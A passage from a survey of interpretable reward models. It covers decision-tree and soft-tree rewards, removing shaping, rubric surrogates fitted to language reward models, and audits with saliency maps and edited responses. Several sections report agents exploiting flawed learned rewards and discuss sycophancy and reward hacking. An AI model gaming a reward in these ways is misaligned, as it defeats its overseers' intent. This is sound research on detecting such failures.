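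The next step divides these returns among the leaves. If flight $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and spends $n_{il}$ of them in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, (g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

The rule spreads each flight's return evenly over its steps, then sets each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it. For example, suppose one flight spends ten steps in leaf X and has a return of 10, while another spends five steps in X and five in Y and has a return of 5. Rewards of 1 for X and 0 for Y would explain both returns exactly. The rule gives 0.83 for X and 0.5 for Y, because Y shares the credit for the second flight's steps in X. The predicted returns are 8.3 and 6.7, which are in the right order but too close together. Bewley and Lecue nevertheless found this rule more robust than several more sophisticated ones.

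The method grows the tree from a single leaf by repeatedly adding the question that helps most. The original version chose questions that put steps from flights with similar returns in the same leaf. The refined version chooses the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Growth stops when no single question reduces the errors or when the tree reaches 100 leaves.

Finally, the method prunes the tree by removing questions one at a time, each time taking the one whose removal does least harm. Out of all the trees along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest value of

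$$\text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

Bewley and colleagues liken pruning to Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing, but pruning is not guaranteed to keep the reward equivalent. Merging two leaves with different rewards gives them the same reward, which can reverse the ranking of some policies.

These steps run inside a loop. The agent flies with the current tree as its reward, an evaluator compares the new flight with some earlier ones, and the method grows a new tree from scratch.

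### How the trees compared with networks

The jet had three tasks. In Follow, it had to turn onto another jet's straight path and stay there. In Chase, it had to pursue a jet that moved erratically, and in Land it had to approach a runway. The trees could use 30 features, such as distance and roll angle, which the team chose with help from aerospace engineers. A program compared the flights using a hidden reward formula, so the researchers could measure regret exactly.

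Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights, and the team ran every combination of task and model ten times. The table shows the median regret, where 0 means performing as well as an agent that uses the hidden formula directly and 1 means performing as badly as a random policy.

| Task | Neural network | Tree grown to reduce wrong predictions | Tree grown to group similar returns |
|---|---|---|---|
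| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The refined trees had about 20 leaves and came fairly close to the networks, except on Follow. Follow is the simplest task on paper, since its hidden reward is a linear formula with three terms:

$$R = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{tilt error}).$$

A linear formula with three weights would reproduce this exactly, whereas a tree has to approximate every slope with steps. The hidden reward for Chase includes a penalty of 100 for flying below an altitude of 50. A tree can represent this penalty with one split, but a linear formula can't unless someone supplies the threshold as a feature. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, though they say this needs more testing.

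Trees also performed well with poor data. Neither the trees' nor the networks' performance fell much until more than about 20% of comparisons had wrong answers, and the networks' lead mostly narrowed as conditions got worse. But a program generated those wrong answers, and the team has not yet tested the jet trees with pilots' preferences.

The best Chase tree has 17 leaves, and someone reading it can see what it got right and wrong. It correctly gives a low reward below an altitude of 50. It has no split at distances below 43.3, although the hidden formula is highest at 20. One leaf wrongly gives a high reward for distances above 73, and Bewley and colleagues traced this mistake to one step of one flight. That flight was the eighth best of the 200, so the averaging rule gave the bad step credit for the rest of the flight. Tracing a network's error to its source this way would be very hard.

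### Trees with soft branches

Bewley and colleagues' trees depend on a list of useful features, which nobody has when the input is an image. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use trees that learn their own questions. Each branching point computes a probability of going left,

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big),$$

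where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. The *soft* reward is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. It changes smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole tree on comparisons. The *hard* reward comes only from the most probable leaf, so a reader can trace it through a few decisions.

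The table compares the two versions with a neural network. The Atari scores are averages of the middle half of the results. "Balanced" means that training included a penalty to make each branching point send about as many inputs left as right.

| Task and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average true reward (maximum 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0 to 3, share of optimal return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
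| Digits 0 to 9, share of optimal return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, score | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout, balanced tree | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider, balanced tree | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

In the digit tasks, each grid square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. With digits 0 to 3, the tree has three branching points, and heatmaps of their weights are easy to understand. One branching point separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the other two split those pairs. With ten digits, the tree is four levels deep, and Kalra and Brown admit that it is hard to tell how the tree sorts the digits.

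Soft trees usually did better than hard ones, but only the hard version gives a short explanation. Someone who trains an agent on the soft reward and reads the hard version of the same tree is reading an approximation of the reward the agent was trained on. With ten digits, the soft tree predicted 90.8% of new comparisons correctly and the hard tree 81.8%, so the two sometimes disagree. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for an agent to learn from in complex games. The Atari scores are weak evidence for this, since they vary greatly between runs, and the hard tree did slightly better on Breakout when training had no balancing penalty.

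### Mistakes that the trees exposed

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward was 1 for each step on which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart went too far, so the comparisons contained little evidence about the cart's position. The resulting tree had only three branching points, and none captured the limit on the cart's position.

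Agents trained on this reward did very well from the usual starting point. When they started near the edge of the track, their average true reward fell to 8.8 with the soft tree and 7.7 with the hard tree, compared with 172.0 for agents trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment* because ordinary tests of the agent would not reveal it. Agents trained on the network's reward had the same problem, averaging 20.7.

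A reader could see the flaw in the tree without training an agent. But this reward has only two inputs, so a plot of the network's score against position and angle would show the same flaw. Atari is a better test because nobody can plot a reward over every possible screen. For each branching point, Kalra and Brown sorted screens by how strongly it sent them left, then looked at the screens at both ends of the ranking.

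In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow whether the player destroys an enemy or loses a life. The tree gave a high reward to screens where a shot was about to hit and 0 to the flash after the hit. Agents trained on either the tree or the network moved to one side of the screen and survived without ever firing. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing instead of the moment the ball hits a brick, which Kalra and Brown also count as misalignment.

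### Small errors and large losses

The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is its average error on a sample of transitions. In the A-B-G chain, where reaching G is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a surrogate might match the original reward except that it gives 0.1 for waiting at A. Its average error over the five transitions is only 0.02. But waiting forever has a return of $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, more than the 0.9 for going straight to G, so the best policy under the surrogate is to wait, which earns nothing under the original reward. If the test sample came from agents that go straight to G, the measured error would be zero.

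The error did so much damage because the agent could collect the excess reward at every step. Errors that vary randomly between steps partly cancel along a trajectory, but a tree gives the same reward to everything in a leaf, so an agent can stay wherever that reward is too high. The Chase tree can't distinguish a distance of 40 from one of 20 unless another feature differs, although the hidden reward is 20 lower at 40. Over a 20-step flight, this difference adds up to 400, four times the penalty for one step below the safe altitude.

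This possible loss apparently didn't happen, since agents using that tree did slightly better than agents using the hidden formula. The tree also penalises moving away from the other jet, which may have kept the agents close to it. Fidelity doesn't reliably predict regret in either direction. On Follow and Land, the refined trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks but had higher regret.

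### Removing shaping before measuring fidelity

Average error can also penalise a surrogate for differences that don't matter. Suppose a network has learned the chain's reward shaped by the optimal values, with penalties of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.19 for the three mistakes and 0 for the correct moves. One surrogate gives 1 for reaching G and 0 otherwise, which is exactly equivalent to the network's reward. Another gives 0 for everything, so it makes every policy optimal. The table shows their average errors on the raw rewards and after Value-Adjusted Levelling with a random policy has removed the shaping from each reward.

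| Surrogate | Error on raw rewards | Error after removing shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching G, otherwise 0 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 0 for everything | 0.076 | 0.131 |

Comparing raw rewards would lead an engineer to choose the useless surrogate. Removing shaping before fitting can also make the surrogate smaller. A tree needs four leaves to reproduce the four different values in the shaped reward but only two to reproduce the goal reward.

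The same problem affects how to interpret the 0.903 correlation that Bewley and colleagues report between the Chase tree's rewards and the hidden formula. The tree's penalty for moving away resembles shaping, with a potential that falls as distance grows, so it may lower the correlation without changing which policies are best in the long run. (It could still affect the agents in this study, which planned only ten steps ahead.)

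Shaping also makes the Breakout tree look worse than it may be. Suppose every brick is worth the same, and the reward at each step is the number of bricks missing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, hitting a brick now adds 1 to the reward at this step and every later one, for a discounted total of 10. Hitting it one step later adds 9. A reward of 10 for each hit gives the same totals, so in a game that never ended, the two rewards would differ only by shaping. But Breakout ends when the player runs out of lives, so a reward for missing bricks also rewards the agent for staying alive. The tree also measures missing bricks only roughly, and without the balancing penalty some of its leaves were never reached. Its reward is therefore not equivalent to the game's score, but rewarding missing bricks isn't enough to show a serious error.

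### Reading the reward that will be used

The best argument for learning a tree from the start is that no one has to measure its fidelity to another model. The tree is the reward, so any mistake a reader finds in it is also in what the agent will optimise. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add that many different models often perform almost equally well on the same task, so engineers can choose a simple one with little loss of performance. They also warn that explanations added after training can be misleading or unstable.

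How much performance is lost by replacing a network with a tree depends on the task. On Chase and Land, the refined trees' regret was 0.07 and 0.04 higher than the networks', which may be acceptable for a reward that engineers can check line by line. On the Atari games, the trees did much worse and were harder to read.

Readable rewards have also been useful to at least one expert. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension* learns a reward from records of how doctors treated low blood pressure. The reward divides measurements into ranges and gives a value to each combination of ranges, which matches how clinicians describe their goals. A clinician who read the reward confirmed parts of it, including features he might have forgotten to list, and thought other parts might be artefacts of the data.

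Even if the network will be deployed, a tree trained on the same comparisons can expose flaws in the data. In CartPole and Beam Rider, the tree and the network went wrong in similar ways, presumably because both learned from the same misleading comparisons. But the network may have other faults that the tree doesn't share, and only studying the network can reveal them. Kalra and Brown leave fitting trees to existing networks for future work. Anyone who tries this should first remove shaping, then search a set of transitions, including some from agents trained on each reward, for those where the tree and the network disagree most.

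## Rewriting a language reward model as weighted criteria

Bewley and colleagues' trees could ask about distance and altitude because engineers had supplied those features. Nobody has a ready-made list of features for a response to a prompt. Researchers therefore describe the features in words, such as "overstates its certainty", and have a language model, called the judge, score each response on them. The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum,

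$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y),$$

where $s_k(x,y)$ is the judge's score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A *rubric* is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them, and a *principle* is a criterion phrased as an instruction, such as "select the more polite output". Anyone can read the words and the weights, but every score still comes from a neural network.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) groups together several methods that recover criteria "from preference data or black-box reward models". Methods that start from people's recorded choices summarise the data, while those that start from a trained reward model's scores simplify that model. Other researchers start from neither and build a new, readable reward model.

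### Summarising people's choices

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the list. They look for the constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that best helps a language model $M$ reproduce the original choices $p_o$:

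$$\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of responses and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
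4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that do not help to predict the choices and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

A judge with no constitution already agrees with most ordinary human choices, so high agreement doesn't show that the principles contributed anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, then derived principles from one half and tested them on the other. The judge agreed with the reversed labels 34% of the time without the constitution and 61% with it, so the principles clearly carried information. What a constitution rewards also depends on the judge. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-4o could follow the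 reversed principles, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same text.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the features before looking at the choices. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then pass the difference through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents its input with a few active features from a longer list. They use 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model writes a description of each feature based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values.

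Finally, a regression estimates how each feature $z_j$ affects the choice:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which keeps a preference for long answers from passing as something else. On LMArena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's win rate by 31 points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19.

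Across seven datasets, all the features together predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

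A feature can appear in this analysis only if some pairs contain responses that differ on it. If every response in the dataset is polite, the choices contain no information about how much people value politeness. A reward model trained on those choices will still give rude responses some score, but readers can't determine that score from a summary of the data.

### How far length goes

Length is the simplest single criterion that might stand in for a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) reported that training on a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model that ordinary reward models gave.

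Later work suggests that length describes individual choices poorly. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Where it applied, it matched 52% of choices in AlpacaEval, 57% in Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena) and 58% in PRISM, a dataset with annotators from many countries. A preference for numbered lists matched 62% to 73%, but it applied to at most 46% of pairs. When Movva and colleagues controlled for length, the effects they had found for refusals and formatting remained.

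These findings are compatible. A language model easily learns to write more, so training can amplify a weak but consistent preference for length. If the people or models evaluating the result share that preference, they will also rate the longer answers as better. A length reward can then have a similar effect to a reward model without matching many of its judgements.

### Fitting a rubric to an existing reward model

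Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, start from a trained reward model. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for the rubric $c$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_c)\big].$$

For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, $p$ is the reward model's probability of preferring $y_1$, and $q_c$ is the corresponding probability for a judge that follows the rubric. The average is over the training pairs. Suppose the reward model prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.9. A judge that gives 0.6 adds 0.23 to the average, and one that gives 0.4 adds 0.55. The objective therefore favors a judge that matches the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

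The method uses reinforcement learning to search for rubrics. A language model writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and a program measures how well the results match the reward model. Training then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that scored well. Between rounds, the method also rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

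OpenAI's researchers applied ARGO to two of their own reward models. One was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies better. A top rubric for the first has eight criteria, and one for the second has six. The rubric for ordinary users gives more weight to concrete results than to accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and lists a preference for accepting the user's premise. The rubric for experts penalises invented details and long menus of options. A third reward model, trained on comparisons of web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

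For the ordinary users' reward model, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to people's choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the choices.

An agreement of 76% leaves a lot unexplained. If differences in the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

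$$\text{agreement} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

so 76% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73. Under the same assumption, picking the best of several responses with the rubric would achieve 73% of the gain in reward that picking with the network would. And because the objective uses only preferences within a prompt, even a perfect match could differ from the network by a prompt shift, which makes it unsafe for selecting data across prompts.

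The rubrics also became less explicit during training. For the experts' reward model, early versions had rules that capped the total score after certain faults, and later ones had percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. A reader can therefore see which criteria count, but not how much inaccuracy the judge will accept for a more direct answer. The judge's own preferences may determine that trade-off, so it would be useful to report how often the judge, given no rubric, agrees with the reward model.

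*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a reward as an explicitly weighted combination of objectives stated in words. Its method, Obj-Disco, proposes objectives by comparing a language model's behaviour at different stages of training, then adds them one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the remaining reward. The paper reports that a sparse weighted combination captures over 90% of the behaviour of popular open-source reward models. But because the candidates come from behaviour that changed during training, the list could omit a feature that the reward model scores highly but that training never brought out.

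### Building a readable reward model from scratch

A *concept-bottleneck* reward model first scores a response on named concepts and then computes the reward from those scores alone. ArmoRM has a similar structure, with 19 labelled scores and a second network that sets their weights for each prompt. In a *sparse-autoencoder reward model*, the concepts are features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's internal activity. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for such features in an existing 7-billion-parameter preference model to analyse that model rather than replace it.

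A name makes a score readable only if the score measures what the name suggests. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks called probes to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model has properly retracted or corrected a false claim, and uses the predictions as a reward. The full system also monitors the model for errors and picks the best of 32 corrections, and it reduced false claims by 58%. The reward has a clear purpose and seems to work, but its name doesn't explain how the probe reaches a score.

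Another difficulty is that a short list of concepts covers little. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and find each dimension's corresponding direction in an embedding. The dimensions accounted for about 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines. For language-model responses, 15 dimensions accounted for 6%, about a seventh of what the best 15 unnamed directions would capture.

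Much of the remaining 94% may have no effect on preferences, because it includes every difference in topic and wording. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, preference models restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random directions. A short list can therefore help when each person has made only a few choices. But a large reward model trained on many more choices may have learned preferences outside the list.

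### Turning a constitution into 329 criteria

Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a criterion would change a trained model's behaviour in the intended way. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a much longer rubric built from scratch. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and a supporting quotation. One item measures how far a clever argument moves a response towards breaking an absolute rule, from 0 if the response keeps to the rule to 2 if it breaks the rule or comes close. Opposite faults have separate items, so the rubric can penalise both harsh and overly gentle feedback.

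Many of these behaviours rarely came up in the experiments, so the team used an active set of 89 items. An item qualified if its scores had at least as much entropy as a yes-or-no item that is "yes" 10% of the time (about 0.47 bits). The team also kept every item it planned to adjust.

They worked with three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and fitted a separate reward for each. The model scored candidate responses on the 89 items. It also read the full constitution, picked the best candidate, then the best of those left, and so on until it had ranked them all. The reward is $r(x,y) = \beta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ holds the 89 scores and $\beta$ their weights. The weights maximise the probability of the observed rankings under the Plackett-Luce model:

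$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of picking the next response from those that remain. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the top response is picked first with probability 0.665, and the middle one is picked next with probability 0.731, so this ranking has probability 0.49. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding the same prompt-dependent amount to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged too. For each language model, the team had 800 rankings, 200 from each of four tasks.

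**Agreement with neural reward models.** Gaebler and colleagues compared the rubric rewards with five existing neural reward models, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. On responses to harmful requests, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was lower on the other three tasks, which covered political questions, sycophancy and job recommendations.

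The harmful requests may have been an easy test, because the candidates for each one included an outright refusal, a toned-down answer and a fully harmful one, which many reward models would rank in the same order. The correlations also appear to pool responses across prompts, in which case a prompt shift in any of the models would affect them. The rubric reward was not trained on the neural models' scores, so the correlations show that its rankings are plausible, not that it explains the networks. Gaebler and colleagues warn that close agreement isn't necessarily good, because existing reward models can favour undesirable behaviour.

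To change a trained model's politics, the team raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They used the new reward to pick the best candidate answer for each prompt, then trained each language model on those answers. As the adjustment grew, all three models' answers became more conservative, including on seven political topics that were not in training. The answers covered a political range comparable to that of existing commercial and open models.

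Raising the weight on four helpfulness items made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. The helpfulness and political adjustments were mostly independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, although more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable.

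These experiments put limited optimization pressure on the reward. They used it to select responses from fixed pools of two to nine candidates, so the language model could not search for responses that exploit the judge. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning on the same reward might lead to reward hacking.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though the constitution discourages it. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Penalising sycophancy made all three models rate the same poem or mathematical solution more consistently, whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The improvement carried over to written arguments, which were not in the training data.

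A single weight is hard to interpret, though. If the items for flattery and sycophancy always received the same score, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or −2 and 3 would give exactly the same reward. Real items overlap less, but with 89 weights fitted to 800 rankings, weight can still shift between similar items. Gemma's positive weight is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that sycophancy itself made Gemma rank a response higher. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that forces most weights to have the sign the constitution implies, and got similar results.

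**Bias in the labels.** In the last experiment, each candidate response recommended one of two jobs to a person, one in a female-dominated occupation and the other in a male-dominated occupation. The team changed more and more of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. Language models trained with neural reward models made increasingly stereotypical recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations. With rubric rewards, the recommendations hardly changed, even when every label favoured the stereotype.

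The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which job each gender should get, so the fit had no direct way to learn the stereotype. The comparison was slightly uneven because the neural models were fine-tuned on 400 hiring pairs, all of which the added bias could affect, while the rubric fit used 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. The missing item still seems the more likely explanation, since those 600 rankings did not concern who gets which job.

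This rubric protects a new reward model from bias, but it would hide the same bias in an audit. If an engineer fitted the rubric to a neural reward model that had learned the stereotype, the weights could not directly represent it, so the rubric would look fair even though the network was still biased.

### What 99% agreement can hide

Suppose a surrogate reproduces a reward model exactly, except that it omits one feature. The feature appears in 1% of responses, independently of everything else, and adds 5 to a score that is otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

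In a random pair of responses, exactly one has the feature with probability $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$. The original almost always prefers that response. The surrogate doesn't measure the feature, so it prefers that response half the time. The two therefore disagree on about 1% of pairs, and the surrogate has a fidelity of about 99%. The Spearman correlation between their scores is about 0.98.

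Best-of-$n$ selection keeps only the top response, which makes the feature much more important. The probability that at least one of 100 sampled responses has the feature is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and when one does, the original nearly always picks it.

| Responses sampled | Original picks one with the feature | Original and surrogate pick the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 99% |
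| 4 | 4% | 97% |
| 16 | 15% | 86% |
| 100 | 63% | 38% |

Training has a similar effect. At the optimum of KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$, the original reward multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^5 \approx 148$, which raises its share of responses from 1% to 60%, while the surrogate leaves it at 1%. If the feature is a phrase that flatters the user, an engineer who trusted the surrogate would not predict the increase in flattery.

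The search for criteria can also screen out rare features. Findeis and colleagues drop principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs by default. Gaebler and colleagues' entropy cut-off would exclude a yes-or-no item that is "yes" 1% of the time, because its entropy of 0.08 bits is far below the threshold. Both choices are sensible for describing typical preferences or saving computation, but they make the resulting criteria less useful for predicting what strong optimisation will find.

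It would be better to check the responses that the original scores highest. In a sample of 1,000, about ten would have the feature, and they would take nearly all of the top ten places. Comparing the scores themselves also helps, because squared errors give more weight to large misses. In this example, the surrogate explains only 80% of the variance in the original's scores despite agreeing on 99% of pairs. Neither check helps if the feature is too rare to appear in the sample.

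### Agreeing on answers but not on reasons

A surrogate that matches a reward model's outputs may still respond to different parts of the text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared the models' log-odds of answering "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the log-odds, a quantity they call attribution.

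For the median pair of models, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variance in the other's, but its attributions explained 45%. In every pair, the models' attributions agreed less than their predictions did. Two models could therefore give similar answers while relying on different sentences.

The models' predictions agreed partly because both models tended to answer correctly. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the shared variance was 66% over all questions, but Chlenski and colleagues found only 42% among questions whose true answer was "yes" and 35% among those whose true answer was "no". Separating the questions this way also narrowed the gap between predictions and attributions, and the gap reversed among questions that both models answered correctly. The pooled figures therefore exaggerate how well the models agree on finer differences in confidence, and the gap for a given pair of models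 depends on which questions are included.

These measurements were made on question-answering models, but they would carry over easily to reward models. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ are $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, so an engineer can compare a rubric and a network in the same way. Obvious cases would inflate agreement here too, since almost any two rewards will score a sensible answer above gibberish. It would be more informative to measure agreement separately on pairs of similar quality, and then check whether the same edits to a response change both scores.

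## Testing what the reward model responds to

An auditor can also test a reward model directly by looking at its scores, changing its inputs, or tracing how its internal parts add up to a score. These tests work on both the original network and a simplified version. They can show that a feature changes the score, but this doesn't necessarily mean the change would affect a policy.

### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

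Michaud and colleagues tested learned rewards for image-based gridworlds and Atari games. They trained each network on the correct reward for transitions from an expert's play, which should give cleaner results than learning the reward from people.

The researchers used two kinds of map to find out which parts of an image affected the reward. A gradient saliency map shows how fast the reward changes as each pixel changes, which suits a small grid where each pixel represents one object. An occlusion map blurs one region at a time and records the change in reward, which suits Atari, where an object covers many pixels. The maps suggested what a network might be doing, and the researchers checked this by making counterfactual inputs by hand, including images that would never occur in the game, and looking at the network's output.

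In one grid, a goal block appeared in one of two corners, and reaching it gave a reward of 1. The network received one image from before each move and one from after. The correct calculation finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second, but the map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it gave 0 when a goal block was visible and 1 when none was. When they removed the goal from the images, the output was close to 1. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0, and with many goal blocks it was negative.

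In the Atari game Breakout, the maps mostly highlighted the ball. In Seaquest they highlighted the score display, because Seaquest updates its display when the reward occurs, while Breakout updates its display one step later. Removing the score display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but didn't change the Breakout network's output.

These findings did not reliably predict how well a policy would do. In a grid with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere, yet policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the correct reward. In Seaquest with the display, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 712, or 41% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. Removing the display, the learned reward's most salient feature, lowered both policies' scores, but the policy trained on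 the learned reward did not fall further behind, scoring 540, or 58% of the other policy's score.

The grid network's rule could cause harm. Michaud and colleagues point out that if some object in the grid made all the goal blocks disappear, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

### Removing shaping before drawing a map

Equivalence helps explain the result with two goals. As in the A-B-G chain, a potential of 1 everywhere except the goal turns the goal reward into a small penalty for each step before arrival and 0 for arriving. The network produced roughly this reward, apart from scale. Its outputs had changed a lot, but the new reward was nearly equivalent to the correct one.

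Shaping can also make a saliency map highlight features when they have no effect on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the learned reward adds shaping with a potential of $-0.1x$, where $x$ is the distance to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the added term is $0.1x - 0.09x'$, where $x'$ is the distance after the move. A saliency map will highlight the agent's position at every step, although position affects the true reward only when the agent is about to reach the goal.

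Searching for a simpler equivalent reward first could remove this term. The search supplies the potential as a second network, so an engineer with access to the reward network's gradients could then draw a map of the simplified reward. But the map would depend on which equivalent reward the search returned. If the search returned the reward shaped by the optimal values, the map could highlight every wall that affects how soon the agent can reach the goal.

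Comparing two routes with the same start, end and number of steps would avoid this choice, because shaping can't change the difference between their returns. The test would apply the same edit, such as removing the score display, to every image along both routes. If the individual rewards change but the difference between the returns doesn't, shaping could account for the whole change on those routes.

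Michaud and colleagues recommend new methods that take equivalence into account and suggest EPIC as a possible starting point. Jenner and Gleave tested simplification only by plotting the reward, and neither paper compares saliency maps before and after removing shaping. A good test would be to check which map better predicts how much a policy's return falls when a highlighted feature is removed from the reward's input.

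### Scoring every one-token response

A language reward model accepts too many responses to list them all, but the one-token responses are easy to list and rank by reward. *Reward model interpretability via optimal and pessimal tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studies the tokens at the top and bottom of this ranking.

If a reward model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an auditor could use a prompt that asks for the best quality in a friend, score every token as an answer, and read the top and bottom of the ranked list. An auditor who scored only a sample could miss a rare token with an extreme score. The method doesn't extend to longer answers, since there are 2.5 billion possible two-token answers.

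One-token responses are also unlike the full answers that reward models are usually trained on, so a high score for "loyalty" doesn't mean that the model gives higher scores to essays about loyalty. Because of the prompt shift, the auditor should compare tokens only under the same prompt.

### Editing a response until the choice changes

For longer responses, an auditor can edit the text and score it again. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with two responses that the reward model has compared. They have GPT-4o make the chosen response worse, or the rejected one better, on each of 15 attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. GPT-4o first identifies the words relevant to the attribute and then mostly edits those, so the rest of the text stays similar.

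An edited response is a *counterfactual* if the edit reverses the reward model's choice and a *semifactual* if it does not. An attribute's flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the choice.

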